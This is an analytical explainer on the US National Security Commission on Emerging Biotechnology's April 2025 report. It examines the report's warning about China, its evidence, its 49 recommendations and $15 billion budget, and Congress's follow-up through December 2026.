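# "Charting the Future of Biotechnology", the April 2025 report of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

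## The Commission and its warning about China

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary advisory body in the US legislative branch, published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. The commissioners warned that China was overtaking the United States in biotechnology and that the US government had about three years to respond. They made 49 recommendations to Congress and asked for at least $15 billion over five years.

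The Commission uses "emerging biotechnology" to mean the design and engineering of living systems and their parts. Gene editing is the best-known example. In 2023 US regulators approved the first treatment for sickle cell disease that uses CRISPR, a molecular tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Another example is biomanufacturing, which means making things with living cells or their components. A company alters a microbe so that it produces a drug, a plastic or a food ingredient, then grows the microbe in tanks. Insulin has been made this way for decades. The commissioners expect far more products of biomanufacturing, including enzymes that separate rare earth metals from mining waste and soil microbes that replace some fertilizer. They also expect AI to speed up all of this work.

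### Who the commissioners are and how they worked

Congress created the Commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, the yearly law that sets military policy. The founding provision, posted on the Commission's website as U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), created 12 seats. Senior members of both parties on the House and Senate armed services committees were to appoint eight members, four of them sitting legislators, and party leaders in the two chambers were to appoint the other four. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan analysts, gives the number of members as 12, but the Commission's *About the Commissioners* lists 11. Four sit in Congress: Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who chairs the Commission; Senator Alex Padilla;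 and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The other seven come from industry, universities, defense and intelligence. They include Michelle Rozo, the vice chair, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Congress gave the Commission a fairly narrow purpose, to make recommendations on biotechnology as it relates to the work of the Department of Defense, though it also told the members to consider competitiveness, investment and the workforce. The commissioners interpreted this mandate broadly and counted economic strength, health, food and energy as parts of national security, which is why much more of their evidence concerns drug companies than weapons.

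From April 2023 to February 2025, the commissioners and their staff consulted more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries and reviewed classified and public material. All the commissioners, including two Republicans and two Democrats from Congress, approved the report. They also wrote a classified annex, so outsiders can't check everything that may have shaped the warning.

Under the original law, the Commission would dissolve 18 months after delivering its final report, and the commissioners repeated that rule in the report. Since the report was released on April 8, 2025, the Commission should have dissolved on October 8, 2026. But the end date had moved, and a week after October 8 the Commission released a paper on fertilizer, which Bergeson (2026) summarized in *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*. In October 2024, Khanna had introduced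 the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), a bill to set the end date at December 31, 2026, and the Commission gave the same date for the expiry of its statutory authority in its September 2026 newsletter.

### The argument

The Commission begins with China's head start in biotechnology. China's government announced plans for biotechnology bases in 2007 and named the field a "strategic emerging industry" in 2011, which brought the field financing, subsidies and diplomatic support. The United States had no comparable strategy in April 2025.

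The commissioners expect Beijing to repeat in biotechnology a sequence they think it has followed in other industries: "First, they steal. Then, they scale." Chinese companies obtain foreign technology, by theft or by lawful purchase. The state then backs a few favored firms so heavily that they can grow fast and undercut competitors. In the last stage, which the Commission calls "strangle", foreign customers have no other supplier, and the government can cut off supply to get what it wants. The report illustrates this with an invented scenario in which researchers in Shanghai find a drug that in effect ends cancer, Americans come to rely on it, and Beijing stops the shipments during a crisis over Taiwan.

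The warning relies heavily on two real companies. One is WuXi AppTec, a contract manufacturer, which develops and makes drugs for other companies. It had 38,000 employees and almost $6 billion in revenue in 2023, and it makes ingredients for drugs against leukemia, lymphoma, obesity and HIV. The commissioners attribute its position to American technology that it gained by buying US firms, and they call it the new Huawei, after the Chinese telecoms company that Washington treats as a security threat. They also state as fact that WuXi AppTec transferred American intellectual property to the Chinese government, but their source is a Reuters story about what US intelligence officials told senators, which is much weaker evidence than a public finding. They mention only briefly that drug companies value WuXi AppTec because it can solve the hardest manufacturing problems in as little as a week,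 which is a fairly ordinary reason for a supplier to do well.

BGI, the other example, reads DNA on a very large scale. It bought the American sequencing company Complete Genomics, and the Commission says state support then let it sell below market prices. The commissioners regard BGI as effectively an arm of the state and worry about the genetic data it collects. Chinese authorities have already abused genetic data collection by gathering genomic data on millions of people in Xinjiang to identify Uyghurs.

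"Charting the Future of Biotechnology" concludes that the United States has three years to act, after which it may fall behind for good, so it should "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." To slow China down, the report recommends limits on Chinese suppliers and on American investment in Chinese firms.

There is plenty of evidence for the acquisitions and the state support, but much less for the final stage, in which China cuts off supplies. The commissioners cite China's 2024 ban on exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. They report a US Geological Survey estimate that a complete ban could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, a small sum for a country that produces nearly $30 trillion a year. They add that the danger in biotechnology is much greater, but give no estimate. The worry is reasonable, since a shortage of cancer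 drugs would do harm that GDP doesn't capture. But it concerns something China could do, and the evidence for it is what China did with metals.

By the Commission's own account, much of the American problem has domestic causes, which slowing China down would not fix. Federal research spending in all fields fell from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6 percent. Investors moved to safer drug projects when borrowing became more expensive. Companies face slow and confusing regulation.

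### The evidence

Chinese companies launched 3 percent of clinical trials in 2013 and 28 percent in 2023. The Commission took these shares from a 2024 study by Sandra Barbosu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and drew the accompanying chart from IQVIA, a health-data company. The chart's heading describes a 25 percent increase, but the share grew about ninefold. The commissioners cite Barbosu's study in nine of their first 109 endnotes, and several indicators that look independent of one another come from this one secondary source. Besides the trial shares, they include China's share of world pharmaceutical output (about 5 percent in 2002, nearly 25 percent in 2019) and the number of licensing deals in which Chinese firms sold rights to their own inventions (15 in 2019, 33 in 2023).

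The largest reversal is in synthetic biology, the branch that redesigns organisms for new purposes. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks which countries produce the field's most highly cited papers. Between 2010 and 2023, Chinese researchers' share of these papers rose from 13 percent to 60 percent, while American researchers' share fell from 45 percent to 7 percent. A change that large is hard to dismiss, even for someone who distrusts citation counts. But the Commission overstates its scope by heading the chart as if the numbers covered biotechnology research in general.

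The financial figures are less reliable. The Commission cites a State Department advisory board for the claim that the market value of Chinese biotechnology firms grew 100-fold between 2016 and 2021, to $300 billion. That implies the whole sector was worth about $3 billion in 2016, less than a single mid-sized drug company. Much of such a rise could come from existing firms listing their shares for the first time, and the data end in 2021, so they don't cover the effect of higher borrowing costs on Chinese firms afterwards. The Commission also cites an article on the trade news site Labiotech for a 400-fold rise in Chinese biopharmaceutical research spending over a decade. That equals about 82 percent growth every year for ten years, and the Commission gives no starting amount. It is believable that both amounts grew, but neither figure is much use for measuring by how much.

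The commissioners also claim that 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depend on Chinese contractors. The figure comes from a survey that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the industry's trade group, released in May 2024. In the executive summary, the commissioners write that these companies rely on WuXi AppTec and other China-based firms for "at least some component" of their manufacturing, so a company with one small contract counts the same as one that makes everything in China. In the introduction, they drop the qualifier and call the American industry "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec alone, which a survey about Chinese contractors as a group can't establish. They don't give the number of companies that answered or the wording of the question in either place. BIO also had an interest in the result, because it was warning lawmakers at the time that a sudden break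 with Chinese contractors could harm millions of patients.

Two other statements about dependence seem to contradict each other. The commissioners write that Americans import "up to 90%" of their most commonly used medicines, such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen, from China. They also write that between 2014 and 2022 China supplied up to 28 percent of US imports of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give a drug its effect. Both can be true if China makes nearly all of a few cheap, old drugs while other countries supply most of the rest. Ingredients and finished pills are also different goods, and a pill from India may contain Chinese chemicals that trade statistics don't trace. But "up to" could mean that only one product reaches 90 percent. The 28 percent figure comes from the same State Department board, while the 90 percent figure has no endnote. The 90 percent figure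 is not a sound estimate of China's share of American medicines, though *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), repeats it without a caveat.

Ibuprofen and acetaminophen are also a poor fit for a report on biotechnology, because manufacturers make them by ordinary chemistry. The commissioners concede, in a passage on the limits of their study, that biotechnology alone cannot fix the drug supply. Even if the United States led the world in gene editing, it could still be buying its painkillers from China.

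### Ahead or behind?

Young and Rozo write in their opening letter that the United States is falling behind in key areas, but at the start of the first chapter the Commission writes, "For now, the United States enjoys the global lead in biotechnology." Both statements can be true, because a country can lead overall while falling behind in some areas.

The United States has the most biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel Prizes, the highest combined market value of biotechnology firms, and capital markets four times the size of China's. China leads in highly cited synthetic biology papers and in public and private spending on farm research. WuXi AppTec gives it a very strong position in contract drug manufacturing, and BGI is among the world leaders in sequencing. China was catching up fast in clinical trials, according to the Commission's data. The commissioners also note that China overtook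 the United States in international patent applications in 2019, but that count covers all technologies.

Most of the American advantages accumulated over fifty years, while most of the Chinese ones are in recent activity. Recent activity is probably the better guide to who will be inventing drugs in 2035. The Commission offers no method for combining the two kinds of advantage, so "overtaking" describes particular fields better than biotechnology as a whole.

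### What the newer numbers add

Data since April 2025 have mostly strengthened the Commission's case on drugs. In *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), a December update, the Commission reported that China listed more than 7,100 clinical trials in the World Health Organization's registry platform in 2024, against about 6,000 for the United States. ITIF's *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) puts Chinese companies at nearly a third of global trials for the most innovative drugs in 2025. The first figure counts trials by country and the second by company and type of drug, but both support the Commission's case. Rozo's language about China also became stronger. In her 2025 *Testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*, given the day the report was released, she told a House subcommittee that China was catching up and had overtaken the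 United States in some areas. By August 2026, in *Prepared testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo, Vice Chair of the NSCEB*, she told senators that China was "no longer merely catching up".

Licensing changed even faster, with Chinese companies receiving 5 percent of the deals with at least $50 million paid upfront in 2022 and 42 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Commission's update. The commissioners call this a rise to "dominance", which is too strong for a minority share in a single quarter. They also report that US companies signed deals worth about $18.3 billion for Chinese drugs in the first half of 2025. Such deals usually include payments due only if a drug succeeds, so the companies may end up paying much less.

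These deals are good evidence that Chinese firms now invent drugs that the world's largest companies want, and that American startups have lost business to them. But they give little support to the strangling stage of the argument, because a company that licenses a drug can obtain the right to develop and manufacture it. A US company with that right could make the drug at home if Beijing stopped exports.

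The update also changes the explanation of China's success. It still cites theft and unfair pricing, but much of the paper is about better regulation. Since 2018, Chinese companies have been able to begin a trial if the regulator doesn't object within a set period. ITIF finds that the wait for approval fell from 501 days to 87. A 2019 law let research companies hire outside factories instead of building their own. The commissioners describe China's policies for steering capital into the industry as "generally viewed as fair and legitimate", but insist that predatory practices reinforce them. They also repeat a claim that every innovative US firm has a Chinese "shadow" copying its work, but admit that their staff could not verify what people told them. If fast approvals explain a large part of the gap, the United States could close some of it by copying them, whatever it does about Chinese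 companies.

Early outside readers mostly repeated the Commission's argument. The Congressional Research Service and CSIS summarized it without testing the numbers, although the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could consider competitiveness beyond defense and China. The trade publication BioCentury came closest to dissent. Its article *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* traced the Commission's approach to the premise that China is weaponizing science, which leads the commissioners to treat biotechnology as a zero-sum game. That seems largely right, although they favor working with China on biosafety "where prudent". In their cancer scenario, American patients have access for years to a cure discovered in Shanghai, but the commissioners treat the story purely as a threat and don't count the benefit to those patients.

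### The three-year deadline

In the summary and introduction, the commissioners do not explain how they arrived at three years. To derive that figure, they would need a measure of leadership, a forecast of when China will pass the United States on it, and a reason why the loss would then be hard to reverse. They opened their December 2025 update by repeating the number, again without a calculation, and added that the window was closing "far faster than anticipated". Without an original forecast, it is hard to tell what they had anticipated. The classified annex may contain such a forecast, but the public deadline rests on the collective judgment of 11 well-informed people.

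Some of the Commission's other dates fit poorly with its three-year window. It spreads its proposed spending over five years. In the update, it cites a projection that Chinese drugs will make up 35 percent of US approvals by 2040, which would be an enormous but gradual change and would still leave them in the minority.

The claim that a lost lead could be permanent is harder to defend. The commissioners predict a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and think that whoever gets there second will never catch up, but other companies built comparable systems after ChatGPT came out. Their other main comparison, computer chips, supports the claim even less. They write that the United States all but lost the ability to make the most advanced chips, then became a global hub for making them again after Congress passed a large subsidy law in 2022. They argue that acting early on biotechnology would avoid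 such an expensive recovery. This is a decent argument for hurrying, but it gives no reason to think that the chance disappears in April 2028, three years after the report's publication.

China has continued to prioritize biotechnology. According to the NSCEB's June 2026 comparison of US and Chinese action, China's new Five-Year Plan lists biomedicine and biomanufacturing among its priorities, while the US government still had no national biotechnology strategy more than a year into the Commission's three-year window for action.

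## How the 49 recommendations and the $15 billion are divided

The Commission responds to this lack of a strategy with 49 recommendations, each beginning with "Congress must" or "Congress should". In most of them, the Commission asks Congress to order a federal agency to act, for example by writing a standard or training its staff. A few concern Congress itself, including one that states a goal without specifying an action: "Congress should receive accurate, timely, and nonpartisan scientific and technical counsel."

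The commissioners say that Congress "must" adopt the 18 recommendations they list as top priorities in the executive summary and "should" adopt the other 31.

Bergeson and Hutton noted that the Commission announced a "final report and action plan" on April 8, 2025. This is a single document. "Action plan" comes from the report's subtitle, and the NSCEB still used it as a name for the report in its July 2026 newsletter. The commissioners have since published discussion papers that build on the report. These include 83 policy options on regulation, by the NSCEB's count, which are separate from the report's 49 recommendations.

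The commissioners sort the recommendations into six groups, which they call pillars, and give each its own chapter.

| Pillar | Recommendations | Of these, "must" | Cost over five years ($ million) | Cost of the "must" items ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prioritize biotechnology at the national level | 3 | 1 | 182 | 32 |
| 2. Mobilize the private sector | 13 | 6 | 2,640 | 1,965 |
| 3. Maximize the benefits for defense | 10 | 3 | 1,412 | 762 |
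| 4. Out-innovate strategic competitors | 9 | 4 | 9,755 | 2,940 |
| 5. Build the workforce | 7 | 3 | 633 | 325 |
| 6. Mobilize allies and partners | 7 | 1 | 520 | 300 |
| Total | 49 | 18 | 15,142 | 6,324 |

### Where the money goes

The fourth pillar, which mainly covers research and biological data, receives 64 percent of the $15 billion. A single research challenge, meant to make the engineering of living things predictable, accounts for $5 billion, a third of the total, although the commissioners rank it only as a "should".

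The top-priority "must" items cost $6.3 billion in total, which is 42 percent of the $15 billion that the commissioners call a minimum. They warn that spending any less could hamstring American innovation, which is hard to reconcile with giving most of the money to lower-priority proposals. Perhaps they ranked the recommendations partly by what Congress could pass quickly, in which case the ranking is a poor guide to what they think matters most.

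The budget also only loosely matches its stated purpose. In what it calls its main recommendation, the NSCEB asks for the $15 billion "to unleash more private capital" into biotechnology. About $1.6 billion would do that fairly directly, through an investment fund for startups and $500 million for purchase commitments by federal agencies and NATO allies. Including the proposed manufacturing plants and a center for drug manufacturing raises that amount to about a fifth of the $15 billion.

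Public research eventually attracts private money because companies build on the results, and this is probably what the commissioners have in mind. But a research program that delivers results in 2030 would not do much for a company that cannot pay for its first factory now.

Sixteen recommendations would cost the government nothing, according to the table. They include most of the measures for slowing China down, such as limits on Chinese suppliers, outbound investment and exports. The only such measures that need funding are a reform of the committee that screens foreign investment and an inquiry into Chinese dumping. Together they would cost $85 million, less than 1 percent of the budget, although slowing China down is one of the two tracks of the Commission's strategy. Rules that cost the government nothing can still be expensive for others. A drug company that has to leave a Chinese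 contractor, for example, pays for the move and may pass the cost on to patients.

Some of the other zero figures are doubtful even if they cover only the government's costs. The commissioners want companies to be able to immediately deduct research spending from taxable income, which would reduce tax revenue, at least in the early years. They also write that regulatory diplomacy (talks with other countries to make their approval rules compatible) needs to be "well-funded", but they recommend no money for it.

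The report also gives two different costs for the same recommendation. In an appendix on data standards, the commissioners ask for $640 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, with $20 million in each of the first two years and $200 million in each of the next three. The funding table lists $890 million, and the commissioners don't explain the extra $250 million. With the lower figure, the total would be $14.892 billion, slightly below their $15 billion minimum.

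### A coordinator in the White House

The commissioners say a national strategy should begin with the first pillar, though it gets about 1 percent of the money. Its central proposal is a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President, which would cost $32 million over five years. The president would appoint the office's director, who would run a small staff and a committee of the agencies involved.

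The director would write and maintain a national biotechnology strategy, assess risks to national security, guide long-term research, and work with regulators to simplify approvals. The office would look for gaps in federal staff's skills and run a public website, biotech.gov. Each year it would send Congress a summary of federal spending on biotechnology and its plans for the next year.

The director would hold a second post in the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, and would oversee biotechnology spending across the departments. This is probably the most important detail of the proposal, because agencies would find it much harder to ignore someone with a say over their money than to ignore a strategy. The commissioners write that earlier attempts at coordination failed to keep up with the science and that none put a senior official in charge. They would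 also have each relevant agency name a biotechnology leader, at about the rank of assistant secretary, to work with the new office.

On April 9, 2025, the day after the report came out, the four members of Congress on the Commission introduced a bill to create the office. The bill would give the president 180 days to set up a National Biotechnology Initiative led by the office, according to NSCEB's summary, *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act* (2025). The bill text published by Senator Alex Padilla's office also assigns the initiative work on the workforce, public information and diplomacy, so the bill covers parts of the fifth and sixth pillars.

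The bill has moved slowly. A Senate committee held a hearing on March 19, 2026, and the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us listed no further step by June (*National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*). In May, the NSCEB was still asking supporters to press for it. In June, Representative Bice proposed an amendment that would instead write the office into the 2022 chips and science law (House Rules Committee, 2026). In late September, Young was still calling for a biotechnology leader who "has the president's ear" (Maddox, 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

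As Young's phrase also suggests, an office with about $6 million a year would depend heavily on the president's support, which Congress can't guarantee by law. BioCentury wrote in April 2025 that it was unclear how the bill would fit with an administration that was shrinking the federal government.

The commissioners would spend almost five times as much, $150 million, on an Office of Global Competition Analysis. The idea comes from a bipartisan 2023 Senate bill that did not become law. The office would continually compare the United States with China and other rivals in technologies such as biotechnology, AI and quantum computing. It would combine classified and public material with commercial data, including some that companies don't publish. It would also run a library for agencies that want to study possible futures, and a platform where thousands of federal scientists could make forecasts.

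The commissioners rank this idea as a "should". It is one of the more useful ideas in the report, because such an office could supply the measurements that their comparison with China lacks.

### Training, schools and green cards

The fifth pillar starts with the government's own staff. The commissioners write that many federal workers have not studied biology since high school and that very few senior officials have training in the life sciences. They want the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to spend $50 million developing courses with separate tracks for leaders, technical staff and purchasing officers. NIST would first define the types of biotechnology jobs and the skills each one needs, as it has done for cybersecurity.

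Another $100 million would pay for more expertise in national security. Some biologists at the agriculture and health departments lack the security clearances to read material directly relevant to their work, so the commissioners want to clear more of them. They also want to keep former officials with clearances on call as advisers, which seems sensible because the government has already paid for their background checks.

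Congress would get $73 million to improve the advice it receives on science and technology. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and staffing at the Congressional Research Service fell by 29 percent between 1985 and 2017. The commissioners propose adding 50 scientists and engineers to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which would roughly double the technical staff of its science and technology team. They also propose a science adviser's office for Congress and a permanent commission on the ethics of new technology.

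For workers outside government, the commissioners want $175 million for training in biomanufacturing and $235 million for education. Employers often can't tell what a training certificate is worth, so the commissioners ask the commerce and labor departments to set common standards. They also note that fewer than 30 percent of biology classes in public high schools include molecular biology. Part of the education money would fund partnerships between high schools and colleges so that students could carry credentials from one school to the next. These would begin with 30 grants a year of $300,000 each. Scholarships would support students who agree to work in government for a period equal to the length of the scholarship.

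The evidence for a shortage of workers is weaker than these plans suggest. The commissioners write that demand for skilled workers has exceeded supply since 2017, but they also write in the industry chapter that biotechnology bankruptcies reached a ten-year high in 2023 and led to layoffs. Both could be true if startups were dismissing researchers while factories lacked technicians. In that case, the training programs would train the right workers, but more biology graduates might struggle to find jobs.

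The proposal for new green cards, which give foreigners permanent residence, may be better value than any of this, since the Commission's table lists its cost to the government as zero. A record 53,000-plus foreign students were taking degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2024, and the commissioners say that immigration rules force many graduates to leave. When Canada offered work permits to holders of American skilled-worker visas in 2023, it filled all 10,000 places in a day. The secretary of homeland security would decide who qualified for the new green cards, with a preference for people from allied countries. The commissioners don't propose a number, so the measure's effect is hard to judge. They pair the proposal with an audit of how the government screens foreign researchers for espionage.

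### Allies as partners and customers

More than half of the sixth pillar's $520 million would go to the State Department's International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. Congress created the fund in 2022, with $500 million over five years, to make telecoms networks and chip supplies more secure. The commissioners want to open it to biotechnology and add $300 million for joint research and safer supply chains.

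The commission also wants NATO countries to buy biotechnology products together through an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if a company can make it to specification. One country's military may need too little of a new material to justify a factory, but several together might need enough. NATO members spent about $1.3 trillion on defense in 2023, so even a tiny share would be a large market.

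The commissioners cite COVAX, the international program for buying COVID-19 vaccines, as a precedent, but they overstate its role when they call it critical to bringing those vaccines to market. The United States joined only in January 2021, after regulators had authorized the first vaccines, and rich countries had ordered most of their doses through their own contracts. The American government's own advance orders would have been a better example, but they don't show that allies can buy together.

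Smaller sums of $50 million each would pay for sharing biological data with allies and for work on international standards. By the Commission's count, China sits on 200 more technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization than the United States does. The commissioners also want a State Department plan for aligning export controls. The main forum for this, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus, so it has made only minor changes to its control lists in recent years.

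### What Congress had done by December 2026

As of June 1, 2026, the Commission itself counted 36 recommendations that had "seen bipartisan legislative action" in at least one chamber. It also counted 29 standalone bills, 26 provisions signed into law, and nine recommendations that appeared in White House executive actions.

That is a good record for an advisory commission after 14 months, but it does not mean that Congress has adopted 26 of the 49 recommendations. The 26 are provisions, and several could come from the same recommendation. The Commission also counts provisions that reflect a recommendation only "in part".

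The annual defense authorization act has been the most successful route for the recommendations, because Congress passes one every year. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, includes one of the 18 "must" items, a restriction on federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. In June 2026, the armed services committees of both chambers approved further biotechnology provisions for fiscal 2027. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3, Congress was still weighing what to put in the bill (The Washington Sun, December 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*).

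Several of the fiscal 2027 provisions are much weaker than the recommendations behind them. The commissioners wanted Congress to require changes to military product specifications that exclude goods made with biotechnology. The provision the NSCEB highlights would have the government's auditors study whether the specifications exclude such goods. Another would require a briefing on shelf-stable blood. The provisions for a program of research prizes and for access to an existing industrial fund are more substantial.

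The money is the hardest part to follow because the Commission counts provisions, not dollars. Its July 2026 newsletter gives no figure for how much of the $15 billion Congress has appropriated. The House spending bills for fiscal 2027 include some additions for defense biotechnology programs, but much of what the Commission highlights in them is guidance in the accompanying committee reports. One report would have the Office of Management and Budget add up federal spending on biotechnology, a task the commissioners had meant for the coordination office. Another encourages the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to assess whether it could link its data for use in AI. Agencies usually follow committee reports, but the reports are not statutes and don't provide money by themselves, so the Commission is, strictly speaking, wrong to say that such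 language has "the weight of law" once a bill leaves committee.

### The 2025 cuts to federal science

The strongest objection to the budget concerns the federal cuts made around the same time. BioCentury pointed out that the Commission completed the report in 2024, before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to elite universities, made deep cuts to the NIH's in-house research and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Commission says its research ended in February 2025, still before most of these cuts. Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* also set the recommendations against the cuts at health agencies, and Endpoints News drew the contrast in its headline, *Amid Trump's research cuts, commission says US risks losing biotech race*.

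The commissioners asked for about $3 billion a year, so a freeze of a few billion dollars could cancel a year of their additions. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the White House asked Congress to cut the NIH by about $18 billion, more than the commissioners wanted to add across the whole government over five years. In the House science committee, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, contrasted the Commission's call for adequate federal funding with a budget that she said would "gut" innovation programs. Congress did not adopt the NIH cut, but the White House proposed deep cuts to science again in April 2026, according to Axios' *Biotech advances face policy and funding obstacles, industry leaders say* (2026).

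The staff losses may matter more than the budget figures because they have already happened. The commissioners want faster approvals and more biologists in government, and both are harder to achieve now that the FDA has lost a quarter of its staff. Training courses for the remaining staff won't replace experienced reviewers. BioCentury also mentions the threatened tariffs on imported medicines, which would hurt drugmakers in some of the allied countries that the commissioners want as partners.

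The commissioners' public statements don't really answer this objection. Rozo told BioCentury that their work was "about getting biotech on the national stage" and making its importance clear to policymakers. NSCEB's *Future of Science* (November 2025) comes closest to a reply. It says that the United States is losing its edge in science as a whole and that new ways of funding research could achieve more. That may well be right, but a new way of awarding grants would have to be enormously better to make up for a cut as large as the one the White House proposed for the NIH.

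## Building American industry and restricting Chinese companies

Much of the second pillar concerns companies that have a working product but no factory. Venture capitalists fund development, and private equity firms fund the expansion of businesses with proven products, but the Commission found that money is much harder to get between those two stages. A plant for testing a process before commercial production can cost $100 million to $200 million. A commercial plant can cost up to $2 billion and take two to five years to prepare.

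First customers are also scarce. Many biotechnology products are ingredients for other companies' goods, so a late delivery can disrupt the buyer's production. This makes companies reluctant to buy first, and the lack of buyers deters investors. The commissioners also heard that Chinese firms offer struggling American startups free custom-built facilities if they move to China.

The commissioners conclude that the market won't meet national security needs without government help. That is plausible for a rocket fuel ingredient that only the military wants. But they also write that many promising biotechnology companies failed to earn attractive returns, and investors may have been right to avoid some of them. Any government help therefore needs some way to identify worthwhile products that investors have neglected, so that it doesn't fund bad ones.

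### Simpler approval

More than 15 federal offices help regulate biotechnology. The Department of Agriculture, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lead, but nobody can settle disputes between them. Agencies spent nearly ten years referring developers to one another over gene-drive mosquitoes, whose engineered genes make their offspring less fertile or less likely to spread disease. The EPA took five years to approve similar mosquitoes altered without biotechnology.

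The Commission wants regulators to judge a product rather than the method used to make it. If breeders could have produced the same plant conventionally, or if regulators have already reviewed something very similar, the plant would get an exemption or a faster review. US agencies have approved non-browning apples and potatoes, but a non-browning avocado would probably still face the full process. Congress would have to change the underlying laws, because in 2024 a federal court struck down a Department of Agriculture rule that exempted some engineered organisms. The proposed coordination office would map the steps for each type of product and run short trials of new testing methods. If the agencies couldn't agree, the White House's regulatory review office would decide.

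The principle is sensible, but the shortage of staff may be the more urgent problem. The report ranks extra staff as a "should", below the exemptions, which it ranks as a "must". Experts told the commissioners that the FDA had nine people working on the safety of foods from engineered plants and microbes, and that the EPA had six reviewing applications to use certain engineered microbes commercially. The Department of Agriculture's plant and animal inspection service received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year between 1992 and 2022, then 43 in 2023. The virus-resistant papaya that rescued Hawaii's growers, which the report presents as a success story, passed all three agencies by 1997 under the patchwork of laws that the commissioners now want to replace.

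### Money for startups and factories

The Independence Investment Fund would invest $1.065 billion in technology startups. The Department of Commerce would set its priorities, and a private manager would choose the companies. The commissioners hope that private investors will follow the fund's lead and that its profits will eventually sustain it, though they acknowledge it may need a second, smaller sum after about ten years. A private manager offers some protection against political favoritism, but a manager who needs profits may pick companies that other investors already like. Only about 30 percent of the money is set aside for biotechnology, and that share, some $320 million, is about a sixth of the cost of the most expensive kind of plant.

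Existing grants for small business research total over $3 billion a year across all fields, much more than the new fund. According to the Commission, no overall strategy guides them, and critics complain that some firms rely on repeated grants without ever selling a product. Choosing recipients better could help startups more than the new fund would, without adding to the spending the Commission proposes.

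The tax law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, restored one tax break that the commissioners asked for. Companies can again deduct the full cost of domestic research immediately instead of spreading it over five years. This mainly helps companies with taxable income. A startup without revenue gets a bigger loss to deduct from future profits, but no immediate cash to build a factory.

Under the commission's plan, the energy and commerce departments would spend $800 million to build and expand shared facilities where companies could test their processes on a larger scale. A process that works in a laboratory flask can fail in a 75,000-liter tank, one of the sizes the commission wants available. One candidate for testing might be a patented method for making acetaminophen from lignin, a material in plants. By the commission's cost estimates, the money would pay for four to eight new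 facilities, or fewer after the planned upgrades to two existing government facilities.

Companies would pay to use these plants, as they do at a publicly built pilot plant in Ghent, Belgium, which gets most of its income from fees. This is the best-designed of the construction proposals because a plant that doesn't meet companies' needs would lose that income and have to change. The commissioners also tell Congress not to build more plants without demand for them.

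The Pentagon would also help companies build their own commercial factories. It has already given 34 companies more than $60 million to plan factories for products such as rocket propellant, jet fuel, ship coatings and textiles for uniforms. In the next phase, it intends to award up to $100 million per company. The $762 million the Commission requests would cover seven awards of that size, so most of the 34 companies would get much less or nothing.

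Congress gave BioMADE, a partnership between the Pentagon, industry and universities, $400 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 for a network of shared plants, but in December 2024 a question about the wording of the law was still keeping it from building the first one, in Minnesota. Van der Kley's *The final BIOSECURE Act* counts 17 biotechnology provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act, and many of them empower the Pentagon to fund research and commercialization facilities.

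### Promising to buy

Advance market commitments, promises to buy products that don't exist yet, would address the shortage of first customers. For products that already exist, the Commission proposes offtake agreements, promises to buy repeatedly over a set period. The energy and health departments would get $200 million for both kinds of promise, and the Pentagon another $200 million. The three departments might buy lubricants for hydropower equipment, new types of vaccine or biologically made concrete for runways.

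An example with invented numbers shows how such a promise can change a lender's decision. A company asks for a $50 million loan to build a small factory and would owe $70 million after five years. The lender thinks the factory has a 90 percent chance of working and, if it works, a 50 percent chance of attracting enough customers. If the factory fails or attracts too few customers, the lender gets back only $20 million by selling the equipment. The chance of full repayment is 45 percent, so the lender can expect 0.45 × $70 million + 0.55 × $20 million, or $42.5 million. That is less than the loan, so the lender refuses.

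If a department promises to buy enough of the product to cover the factory's running costs and its debt, repayment depends only on whether the factory works. The expected repayment rises to 0.9 × $70 million + 0.1 × $20 million, or $65 million, so the lender can now make the loan.

The government owes nothing if the factory fails, and if it succeeds, the government gets something it needed anyway, provided that officials chose the product well. But the promise doesn't show that anyone else wants the product, and the factory could close when the government stops buying. The $400 million budget would also support at most five factories like the one in the example, which would require the department to commit at least $70 million. A lender would also give less weight to a promise that depended on new money from Congress each year. "Charting the Future of Biotechnology" lists single-year budgets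 among the reasons that government demand is erratic.

### Ethics for military biotechnology

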